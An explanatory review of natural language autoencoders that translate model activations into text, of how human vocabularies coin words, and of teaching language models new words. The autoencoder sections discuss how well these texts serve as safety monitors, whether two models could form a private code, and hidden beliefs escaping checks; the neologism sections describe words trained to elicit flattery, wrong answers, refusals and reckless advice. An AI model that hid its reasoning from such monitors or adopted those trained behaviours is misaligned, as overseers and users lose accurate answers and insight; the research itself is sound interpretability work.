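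Lek and colleagues found even more false or unsupported claims in texts from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The input contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Even so, a separate model that read only these texts picked the true continuation of the input from ten options at least 96% of the time. One passage said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and gave the singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's text was right that the passage was giving somebody's real name, but it supplied several invented names, including Kristopher Ellis.

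It is unclear whether training makes this problem worse. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same. But when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the FVE rose.

Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward. Their Flow-NLA adds random noise to the activation and rewards texts that help a reconstructor remove it. In the compass example, a noisy activation that seems to point north-east could really be north or east, so "north or south" is now useful and gets credit. The table compares the two rewards with Anthropic's released NLAs:

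| Model and method | Picked the true continuation | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released NLA | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard reward | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, released NLA | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard reward | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B, standard reward | 96.0% | 81.3% |
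| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's texts were about as useful and contained fewer false claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

Rewarding true statements directly has a different drawback. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the texts became vague. For example, one input was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy described an academic event, probably at a university. Using the reward only in the last 50 rounds of training made the texts more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

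### Starting from false summaries

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write plausible summaries, so researchers in 2026 tested the effect of bad summaries. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

In one version, every summary ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 rounds. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of the texts still mentioned Carthage. These results are encouraging because they suggest that training removes material unrelated to the activation.

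In the most revealing version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. The two NLAs ended up with almost the same FVE:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the input text. After the false start, 99.3% of the final claims were implausible, but the reconstructions were nearly as good. Even the normal NLA's claims became less plausible during training.

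Part of the explanation may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, even when trying to say only false things. The last word matters a lot for reconstruction. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the input, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have been informative. If Claude tells one kind of lie about recipes and another about court cases, the reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the kind of lie.

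The study used one small model and less training data than Anthropic did, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims although its FVE was only 0.61, so a higher FVE does not guarantee more truthful text.

The evidence so far suggests that the two models have not developed a private code, though false claims could also be a sign of one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, reordered their points and translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely on the ordinary meanings of the words, even when the claims are false.

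### Describing the model or its input

A description can be accurate but reveal nothing about the model if the activation mostly records what the model has just read, because the verbalizer could work out the input and describe that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a 2025 paper about earlier methods of this kind, reports that a model given only the input extracted facts as well as those methods or better.

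The same worry applies to NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to work from the last 12 tokens of the input instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. In a smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the exact last 64 tokens gave 0.81, more than the NLA's own texts did. A good FVE may therefore largely reflect how well a text conveys the recent input.

But the texts sometimes contain information that the input doesn't state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. NLAs made for the original models named the word at 14–27% of positions. A clever reader might have guessed the word from the hints, so this result is only suggestive.

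In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies like "king − man + woman = queen". The verbalizer's descriptions mostly included the right answer and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. No single input produced these combined activations, so the verbalizer could not have succeeded just by recovering one.

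Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the age group of bloggers, and the period in which books were written. The model was usually more accurate when it read the NLA's texts about its own activations than when it read the original documents. It seems to have represented information that it couldn't report when asked. However, the verbalizer is also a language model, so it might have added some inferences of its own.

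Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues developed, answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Researchers train them on activations paired with questions whose answers are already known. Users can ask about one particular thing, such as whether a model represents its user as Russian, but the question itself may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change an oracle's scores by about ten percentage points, and that their oracles gave confident but made-up answers. It is harder to find one particular fact in an NLA's text, but the verbalizer writes that text without being given a question that could suggest an answer.

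### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a text can pass the reconstruction test by picking out the right activation while being wrong about what that activation does.

Their example is a text with two parts. The first says that the activation goes with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction further from the original. A text could therefore score well and still be wrong about what the model is doing.

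*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found evidence of a related gap by using an NLA's own reconstructor to judge which of several texts best matched an activation. The correct text matched better than texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it matched better than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from the chance level of 50%. The test was small, used one NLA and covered only claims about the conversation, which should be easier to get right than claims about the model's reasoning.

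In a partial reply, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that when they deleted claims from the texts one at a time, removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. The reconstruction score therefore depends to some extent on truth, but too unreliably to check individual claims. Šekrst and Geld answer that false claims close to the truth also helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measures closeness to the truth instead of truth itself. They add that the experiment tested only claims about the input, not claims about what the model was doing.

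Both sides agree that a good reconstruction does not prove that a text is true. Anthropic says it reads the texts for general themes and tries to confirm its findings by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring positions, because these are more often true.

Two of their cases show how this can work. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Opus reported the correct answer, 491. The texts suggested that Opus had computed the answer beforehand. The researchers confirmed this with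 an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output.

Šekrst and Geld think these checks are least available where people most need them, such as when a model may be hiding what it believes. Even when steering works, it may not identify the state involved. The experiment with even numbers shows that some state affected Opus's choice, but that state could be a belief about the reward, a memory of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer. This matters because Anthropic already uses NLAs in safety audits.

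This argument doesn't show that the explanations are usually wrong, and it applies to other methods too. The detection score for a short label has a similar weakness, because it tests when a feature is active, not what the feature does. But the problem is easier to miss in a long, fluent text, because a phrase like "softening bad news" sounds more like an explanation than "apology words" does.

They suggest separating the parts of a text that identify a state from the parts that explain it, and testing the explanations by experiment. A researcher could edit the claim about softening bad news and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the FVE doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its answers become blunter.

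NLAs may be weak at this kind of explanation. Bazzani and Mossing cite research in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Their own attempts to improve NLAs did not help them tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better wording would not solve the problem.

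Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* tried to describe what a model's layers do, instead of describing a single activation. The verbalizer received the difference between the model's activations before its first layer and after its last, and had to describe how the layers produced that change. The FVE rose from 0.12 to 0.50 during training. Hao then checked whether 100 of the descriptions plausibly predicted the next word and correctly named the words that the layers had made more or less likely. Only 20 passed both checks, and 24 passed neither. The model had just half a billion parameters, so a larger one might do better.

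## How do human vocabularies grow to cover new concepts?

People who keep needing the same long description usually replace it with a word, so no living language has a fixed vocabulary. Linguists can partly predict how speakers will make a new word and which subjects will need one. Getting other people to adopt the word and use it in the same way is often harder than inventing it.

### Ways of making a word

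*From sunblock to softblock* (Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) sorts two lists of new English words by how speakers formed them. The first list contains nouns that became much more common in American books, newspapers and magazines after 1990, and the second contains words that became popular on Twitter from 2011. Some words fit more than one category.

| Route | Example | Print | Twitter |
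|---|---|---|---|
| Joining whole words (compounding) | laptop | 45% | 19% |
| Adding a prefix or suffix (derivation) | wellness | 29% | 20% |
| Borrowing from another language | falafel | 14% | 11% |
| Changing the part of speech | startup | 7% | 8% |
| Abbreviating | blog | 6% | 20% |
| Joining parts of words (blending) | camcorder | 4% | 14% |
| Giving an old word a new sense | firewall | 4% | 4% |
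| Changing the spelling | byte | under 1% | 13% |

The figure for new senses is almost certainly too low because the lists consist of words that became much more frequent. They miss words like "mouse", which was already common when engineers applied it to a pointing device. In *Infinite Mixture Chaining*, Yu and Xu (2025) describe giving old words new senses as a dominant way of naming new things in English.

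Speakers rarely invent a word from nothing. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann chose "quark" for its sound but took the spelling from James Joyce. The mix of methods speakers use to form new words also depends on their language. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, which makes it easy to build a word from single syllables. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) gives the example of *gapbunssa*, a sudden awkward silence, which keeps one syllable from each of three words.

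### Reusing words without causing confusion

An old word is an easy name for a new concept because people already know how to say it, but listeners may not realize that the speaker means something new. Thomas Brochhagen and colleagues studied this problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analyzed 1,995 languages from 193 families, according to *Why do both birds and planes have wings?*, a press release from Brochhagen's university, UPF in Barcelona. They found 25,138 cases where one word names two concepts, such as Catalan *llengua* for both "tongue" and "language". In another 193,587 cases, two words shared a part, as "grandfather" and "grandmother" do.

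The researchers expected the outcome to depend on how similar two concepts are and how often they come up in the same situations. *Reuse what you can, differentiate what you must*, an account by one of them, gives these examples:

| Concepts | Similar in meaning? | Same situations? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, suck | Yes | Rarely | One word for both |
| Ankle, wrist | Yes | Often | Two words that share a part |
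| Beard, two | No | Rarely | Two separate words |

If one word meant both "ankle" and "wrist", a doctor could not tell from the word which joint hurt. Two words that share a part avoid this confusion and are still easier to learn than two unrelated words. Colour naming shows a similar balance between effort and accuracy.

This is only a tendency, however. *The interaction between cognitive ease and informativeness shapes the lexicons* (Brochhagen and Boleda, 2022) reports that at least 135 languages have one word for both toes and fingers, though these seem about as easy to confuse as ankles and wrists. Spanish speakers, for example, call either one a *dedo* and add "of the foot" when the difference matters.

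Two words can also share a few sounds by accident. To reduce this problem, the researchers counted only patterns that occur in several language families, and their results held when they made this rule stricter or looser. *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* (2026) reports that such patterns have proved highly accurate in manual checks.

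A more important limit is that the study compares finished vocabularies, so it doesn't directly show what speakers did when a concept was new. The press release mentions "bank", which means both a financial institution and the side of a river. The two senses entered English from different languages, so English speakers didn't extend one to make the other. The example shows only that a shared word causes little confusion when the context makes its meaning clear.

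### Short names and informative names

Xu, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Word reuse and combination support efficient communication of emerging concepts*, examined how speakers of English, French and Finnish named new concepts over the past century. They assumed that a good name is short and also helps a listener who has never heard it. The cost of a name is

−log₂ P + β × length

where P is the probability the listener gives to the intended concept, and β is the cost of each extra letter.

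As a toy example, suppose somebody in the 1960s wants to mention a computer mouse to a person who has never heard of one:

| Name | Letters | P | −log₂ P | Cost at β = 0.25 | Cost at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 5 | 1/32 | 5 | 6.25 | **10** |
| hand pointer | 11 | 1/4 | 2 | **4.75** | 13 |

The compound is better than the old word when being understood matters more than brevity. In the real data, the names people adopted balanced the two better than random alternatives or near-synonyms, such as "strongbox" for "locker". Literal names like "birthday card" did better than figurative ones like "dish" for an antenna. But the researchers measured meaning from dictionary definitions, which don't mention that a computer mouse looks like the animal, so they may have underrated figurative names.

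Once everyone knows a word, they no longer need its parts to understand it, so only its length matters. People should therefore prefer short, reused words for the things they mention most. In *Predicting strategy choice in word formation*, Xu, Kemp and colleagues (2023) studied 109 English meanings from the 20th century, 63 expressed by reusing an old word and 46 by a compound. As expected, people generally mentioned the meanings with reused words more often. A statistical model fitted to meanings from before 1950 correctly predicted which method was used for 77% of later ones, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common method.

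These frequencies were measured after each meaning had its name, so a short name may have led people to mention the thing more often. More surprisingly, the researchers found no evidence that very unfamiliar concepts were more likely to get compounds, though the sample was small.

### How one sense leads to another

The English word "face" first meant a part of the body. It came to mean an expression, as in "funny face", and then a surface, as in "the face of a cube". The University of Toronto's *U of T study uses algorithms to predict how word meanings change* gives this example to explain a 2018 paper on how new senses develop from old ones.

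*Mental Algorithms in the Historical Emergence of Word Meanings* (Ramiro, Malt and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of that research, tested several possible rules for which sense a word gains next. The new sense might be the one closest to the word's original sense, its most recent sense, its most typical sense or the average of all its senses. It might also be the one closest to any single existing sense, a rule the researchers call chaining.

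They measured closeness with a historical thesaurus that arranges dated senses in categories within categories:

similarity = 2 × levels shared ÷ (depth of first sense + depth of second sense)

For example, "game" can mean a festive event, five levels down, or an ancient sporting contest, six levels down. These senses share their top two levels, so their similarity is 4/11, or about 0.36. The researchers applied the rules to about 6,300 common English words with senses going back 1,000 years. Every rule predicted the order of the senses better than chance, and chaining did best.

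Chaining can gradually extend a word to very different things. "Game" meant amusement in Old English. It later came to mean hunting for sport and the hunted animals as well, and by 1848 it also meant their meat. A board game and a roast pheasant have almost nothing in common, but English speakers easily use the same word for both. A neuron that responds to several different things is therefore less unusual than it first seems.

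The test was fairly easy, because the researchers already knew which senses each word would gain and predicted only their order. Yu and Xu tried to predict which existing words people would use with a new concept. For example, English speakers used "store" first with food, then with electricity and later with passwords. Their model grouped a word's earlier uses into clusters and compared the new concept with each cluster. They report that it reconstructed changes in several kinds of words and in more than one language.

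### Where new words appear

Speakers might coin words to fill gaps between existing words, or because they have started talking more about a subject. Ryskina, Rabinovich and colleagues (2020), in *Where New Words Are Born*, tested both ideas on 1,000 nouns that were over 20 times as common in 1990–2012 as in 1800–1989, including "email", "sushi" and "rehab". They used word embeddings to estimate where each noun would have fallen among the older words, and then took two measurements:

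- **Density** is the number of older nouns whose similarity to the new one is above a chosen threshold.
- **Growth** is how steadily those neighbours had been becoming more common. Each neighbour gets a score from −1 (less common every decade) to 1 (more common every decade), and growth is the average.

A word with three neighbours that score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 has a density of 3 and a growth of 0.6.

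The new nouns had fewer neighbours than established nouns of similar length and frequency, and their neighbours had been growing faster. Growth was the more reliable sign. In the strictest comparison, it separated new nouns from old ones at every threshold, while the number of neighbours clearly did so only when the researchers included distant ones. The neighbour counts are also harder to trust because the new nouns' positions were estimates, and an error could easily put a noun in an emptier area than it belongs in.

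The 2026 study found similar gaps around new words on Twitter but weaker evidence for growth, perhaps because it had only four years of earlier tweets.

The subject also affects how a language gets a new word. Most of the new food words were borrowings, such as "pesto" and "salsa", because the food and its name arrived together. Many technology words were compounds, such as "database". On this evidence, a gap in the vocabulary is unlikely to be filled unless people are also talking about the subject.

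### How umami got its name

People tasted umami for thousands of years before anyone identified it as a separate taste. In 1908 the Japanese chemist Kikunae Ikeda investigated the flavour of kelp broth, which seemed to him different from sweet, sour, salty and bitter. He isolated glutamic acid from the kelp and named its taste *umami*, from *umai*, "delicious". Anyone who had drunk the broth would have understood the phrase "the main taste of kelp broth" just as well as the new word.

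For decades, many scientists outside Japan doubted that umami was a fifth taste and thought glutamate only strengthened other flavours. Ikeda pointed out that asparagus, tomatoes, cheese and meat also have this taste, so people who had never eaten kelp could find examples. In 1909 a company began selling monosodium glutamate as a seasoning, which gave cooks a nearly pure sample. Other Japanese researchers later found substances with a similar taste in dried fish and mushrooms, so "umami" became the name of a taste rather than of one chemical. Around 2000, biologists identified receptors in the mouth that respond to glutamate, which made it much harder to argue that umami was a mixture of the other tastes.

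English speakers eventually borrowed the word "umami", although they already had "savoury". "Savoury" was a poor substitute because it also covers salty food and almost anything that isn't sweet. The new word let researchers ask precise questions, such as which foods have the taste and whether it has its own receptor. But it was useful only because they could already agree on examples of the taste.

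### What makes a word last

A new word survives only if people keep having a reason to use it. Xu and colleagues' 2024 study cites research showing that speakers are more likely to adopt new words they hear often, and that frequent words tend to survive. A word coined early can therefore prevail over a better one coined later. Cooks had managed without the word "umami" for centuries, but scientists and seasoning companies had a continuing reason to use it.

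People also need shared examples, because a definition doesn't settle doubtful cases. Even one example can help. Kim and colleagues asked commercial language models to define Korean words that were newer than their training data. The models defined 11% of the words correctly when given only the word, and 31% when also given one sentence that used it.

Someone must then correct mistakes, or each speaker can extend a word in a different direction until speakers no longer mean the same thing by it. The community doesn't have to prevent every change, but people have to notice disagreements and have some way to settle them.

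Many words also depend on experts for their meaning. In *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. But he still meant elms when he said "elm", because some people in his community could tell the difference and he was willing to defer to them. He called this the division of linguistic labour. People can likewise buy and sell gold without knowing how to test it. A few people can barely taste glutamate, but they can still use the word "umami" correctly by relying on everyone else.

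Some words don't need experts. Putnam's example was "chair", which most adults can apply without help. The other conditions are also generalisations from cases like umami, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that a word refers to anything real. Chemists used the word "phlogiston" for most of the 18th century, with standard examples and acknowledged experts, but the substance turned out not to exist.

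### When only one side can perceive the thing

Putnam could have learned to recognise elms. Sharing a word is harder when one side can't perceive what it names, but still possible. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues found that people born blind reason about colour much as sighted people do. For example, both groups expect natural things of the same kind to match in colour more reliably than many manufactured things do. The two groups agreed less about the colours of particular objects, which blind people mostly have to learn from others.

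Blind people can trust what they hear about colour because so many sighted people independently agree. Agreement was weaker about "N-rays", a new kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. He said observers could detect it as a slight brightening of a faint light. Many French scientists reported seeing the effect, but others abroad could not. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed an essential prism in the dark. Blondlot kept reporting the same results, and scientists soon stopped using the word.

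If only a neural network can recognise a pattern, people will find it difficult to check its answers independently. Another copy of the network would probably give the same answers, but it would also make the same mistakes. Researchers can instead record when a feature is active, much as a chemist who can't taste umami can still measure glutamate. These records would show whether the network applies a word consistently, but they might not teach people to recognise the pattern themselves.

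## Can people and models share newly coined words?

Blind and sighted people share words for colours, although only sighted people can see them. Hewitt and colleagues want people and neural networks to share words in a similar way. Researchers have since taught new words to several language models, which learn to follow them quite well. But nobody seems to have used such a word yet to teach a person a concept that only a machine had.

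### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines, which have different sets of concepts. Some concepts may belong only to machines, such as whatever led AlphaGo to its 37th move, and others only to people. Ordinary words should work best where the sets overlap, but Hewitt and colleagues expect that a careful look would reveal differences between human and machine concepts even there.

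Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017. Its activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, so the researchers called it the "sentiment neuron". Someone who reads that name will probably assume that the neuron handles sarcasm and mixed feelings roughly as a person would. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a small M attached, as a reminder that this is the machine's version and that nobody yet knows how it differs from the human one. The reminder is useful, but people will tend to drop the M. A completely unfamiliar word would be a stronger warning, but it would give no clue to what the neuron does.

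A new word also has to be neither too specific nor too general. No language has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because nobody would need it twice, while "thing" covers so much that it conveys very little. Descriptions of networks can have the same problems. The full calculation inside AlphaZero is exact but too detailed for anyone to follow, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position" is easy to follow but too general to predict many moves. Hewitt and colleagues think good words would fall in between, though they offer no method for finding the right level.

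They add that a word only helps people who are already close to understanding the concept, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Once people have the word, they can combine it with others, as English speakers did with "houseboat" and "courthouse". For example, someone could ask a model for a short answer that is good by the model's own standards.

### Four objections

Some people expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Models that could barely write a coherent paragraph a few years ago now write poems and code, so their concepts may keep moving closer to ours. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people still can't make sense of adversarial examples, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap because they will do things people don't know how to do. But a system can outperform people without having concepts they lack. A chess program can beat a grandmaster by looking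 further ahead, using only ideas the grandmaster already has. The reply is more convincing for systems like AlphaZero that learn mainly from their own results.

Hewitt and colleagues respond to people who think existing words are enough by asking us to imagine having no word for "house" and having to describe one every time. This is a good argument for abbreviations, but their opponents can accept it, because anyone can write a long description once and agree to call it X. Lacking a word was also only a small disadvantage in the experiment with English and Chinese category words. A new word would add more if people could learn it from examples before anyone could define it.

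A third view is that researchers need a complete map of a network's features and the circuits that connect them. Hewitt and colleagues doubt this is practical for large models. They also point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't really understand the worm. The comparison is slightly unfair, because researchers can read every number in a network and rerun it with any change they like. But they would still have to find words to label the map.

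Finally, some researchers would rather describe the exact mechanism than use abstractions. Hewitt and colleagues ask whether such a description should stop at layers, neurons, computer code, silicon or atoms. They are right that any useful explanation has to leave something out, since an account of a chatbot in terms of atoms wouldn't be useful. But this isn't a reason to prefer words, because an equation or a short program also leaves things out and may describe a mechanism better.

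### Teaching a word to a model

A language model has a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in its vocabulary, and looks it up whenever the token appears in its input. Neologism learning adds one more vector:

1. Freeze the model, so that training cannot change any of its existing numbers.
2. Add a new token, and start its vector as a copy of the vector for some unrelated word.
3. Collect questions, each with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. After each question, add a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the blank.
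4. Adjust only the new vector, in small steps, until the model prefers the first kind of answer.
5. Use the new token in prompts like any other word.

Because the rest of the model stays the same, anyone who leaves the word out gets exactly the original model.

In their first small trials, Hewitt and colleagues taught Google's Gemma a new word for varied answers. When they asked Gemma, without the new word, to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Using the word made its guesses much more varied.

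Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly. The training objective that worked best for them depends on how the probabilities of the two answers change. Suppose training makes the wanted answer *c* times as likely as it was in the original model, and the unwanted answer *r* times as likely. The loss is then

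−log σ(β log(*c*/*r*)) − log σ(β log *c*)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is always between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Before training, *c* and *r* are both 1 and the loss is 1.39. If the wanted answer becomes ten times as likely and the unwanted one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.82 when β is 0.2. The first term rewards a bigger difference between the two answers. Training could achieve that by making both answers less likely, as long as the unwanted one fell further, and the second term discourages this.

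The researchers trained seven words on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, using 700 questions for training and 100 others for testing. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training answers each word closed. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. A word that brought Gemma's average down to 22 would close about half of that gap.

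| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
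| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Figures above 100% mean that Gemma went further than the training answers. Six of the seven words worked almost perfectly. The last three columns show the results of replacing each word with the English Gemma gave when asked what the word meant.

The words were less reliable in unfamiliar sentences. For five of them, the average fell from 101% in the original request to 75% across several wordings, and to 52% in requests that combined two words. Longer training on 16 different wordings raised the 75% to 96% and the 52% to 76%.

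### A "lack" answer

In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a token they had invented as a word for single-sentence answers. Its list included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". The response also included a made-up pronunciation and a false etymology, according to which the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

The researchers tested one of these by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. The effect was even stronger in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new token. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe and a "lack" answer, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by an instruction to repeat.

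Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that models treat as equivalent to another although people see no link between them. They don't think "lack" works by resembling a word such as "laconic", because the two share no word-pieces. Among other nouns, "statement" closed 86% of the gap for single-sentence answers and "text" closed 60%, but "record" had no effect.

The link may not be invisible to people. Someone asked for a "lack answer" might guess that something should be missing and keep the answer short. Only a test with people could settle this. Both models also come from Google and may have learned from similar data, so the result doesn't show that models in general share the synonym.

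### Can a model explain its own word?

A model that could explain its new words would help people learn them. To get the long descriptions in the table, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what answers of that kind are like. For comparison, they also asked similar questions that left out the word. Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned the answers into a single instruction. The researchers replaced the word with this instruction to see whether it produced the same behaviour, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

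The average of 83% is impressive because the training examples never described the concepts. But Gemini wrote the final instructions, and it may have based them partly on Gemma's writing style as well as its descriptions of the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", because Gemma may have used that word more often while answering.

Plug-in evaluation can also give a wrong description a high score. The training examples for "wrong answers" contained factual errors, but the description called for Gemma to reply with random words or characters, or to refuse. The description still scored 127%, presumably because the scale for wrongness doesn't distinguish a false answer from a useless one.

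Some of the synonyms seem to come from the existing word whose vector was copied to start training. The new word for frequent use of "like" started with the vector for "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for it. None of these made Gemma use "like" much more often. The new word for short answers started with the vector for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

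Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar problem in larger models. They trained words for harmful behaviour, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports, and started each word as a copy of "thing". They then asked three models 90 times each for a one-word meaning of the sports word:

| Model | Common answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen | imbalance (24), slight (6), risky (4), wrong (4), careless (3), negligence (3) |
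| Gemma | understand (30), lied (19), succeed (14) |
| OLMo | entity (20), object (16), thing (8) |

Only Qwen's definitions have much to do with recklessness, and OLMo's mostly describe a thing. Yet at least 93% of the time, all three models could use the word to recognise reckless advice or to choose the more reckless of two answers. A model can therefore apply a word correctly while giving a useless definition of it.

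Conversely, a word can produce the right behaviour without working as a name. In a pilot study with two smaller Qwen models, Africa and Holmes trained some words only through requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer". These words failed in 11 of 12 cases when the models had to pick out new examples of the concept. Words trained with questions, such as whether an answer shows the concept or which of two answers shows more of it, passed for every model and concept, with one narrow failure in 18 runs.

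Africa and Holmes also trained their models to write the new word, which Hewitt and colleagues had not allowed. This is closer to sharing a word, because both the person and the model can use it to communicate. Producing the word was harder for the models than recognizing it. When Gemma had to supply the word for reckless sports or financial advice, it was right only 44–65% of the time.

### Combining three words

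Hewitt and colleagues also trained three words together, one each for short answers, answers with many numbers, and "likely" answers. An answer counts as likely if Gemini, the stronger model, gives it a higher average probability than it gives a reference answer. Of the concepts in their study, this comes closest to being one that only machines have. English can define it, but a person who read two answers would have little idea which one Gemini would give a higher probability.

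| Requested | Short | Many numbers | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| Many numbers | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| Likely | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| Many numbers and likely | 4% | 77% | 24% |
| All three | 39% | 47% | 67% |

The new word for "likely" worked much better than putting five examples in the prompt, which made only 28% of answers likely. The trained words also did better when the researchers asked for all three properties at once. Their success rates had a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of the three is low, of 0.48, against 0.39 for the examples. The examples did better than the other two words used on their own, by 92% to 74% for short answers and 98% to 97% for numbers.

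However, asking for a short answer produced likely answers slightly more often than asking for a likely one did, so Gemma may have learned the word mainly as another way of saying "short". Hewitt and colleagues disagree, because only 4% of answers were short when they asked for numbers and likelihood together. The combined request produced likely answers only 24% of the time, but that is more than the 10% for numbers alone, so the word seems to mean something more than shortness, though perhaps not much more.

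### Did these concepts need new words?

English already had phrases for the seven simple concepts. The researchers had produced the training answers by giving a stronger model instructions such as "Be as concise as possible" or asking it to flatter the user. The results usefully show that a single vector can carry what such an instruction conveys, but they can't show that English had no way to convey it.

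In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words for Mistral 7B, one for answers under 50 words and one for answers suitable for young children. They compared these words directly with plain English instructions and with fine-tuning, which adjusted about 3.4 million numbers instead of the 4,096 in one new word's vector.

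| Method | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

Plain English did about as well as the new word in one case and clearly better in the other. The poor result for fine-tuning on short answers came mostly from a fault that made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit. The fine-tuned model's median answer closed 87% of the gap. Park and colleagues didn't look for better fine-tuning settings, so their study is weak evidence about which method is best in general.

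When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe the new word for children's answers, it sometimes used words that don't exist, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". They think these were probably misspellings of the new word rather than names for machine concepts, because the new word had never appeared in an answer during training.

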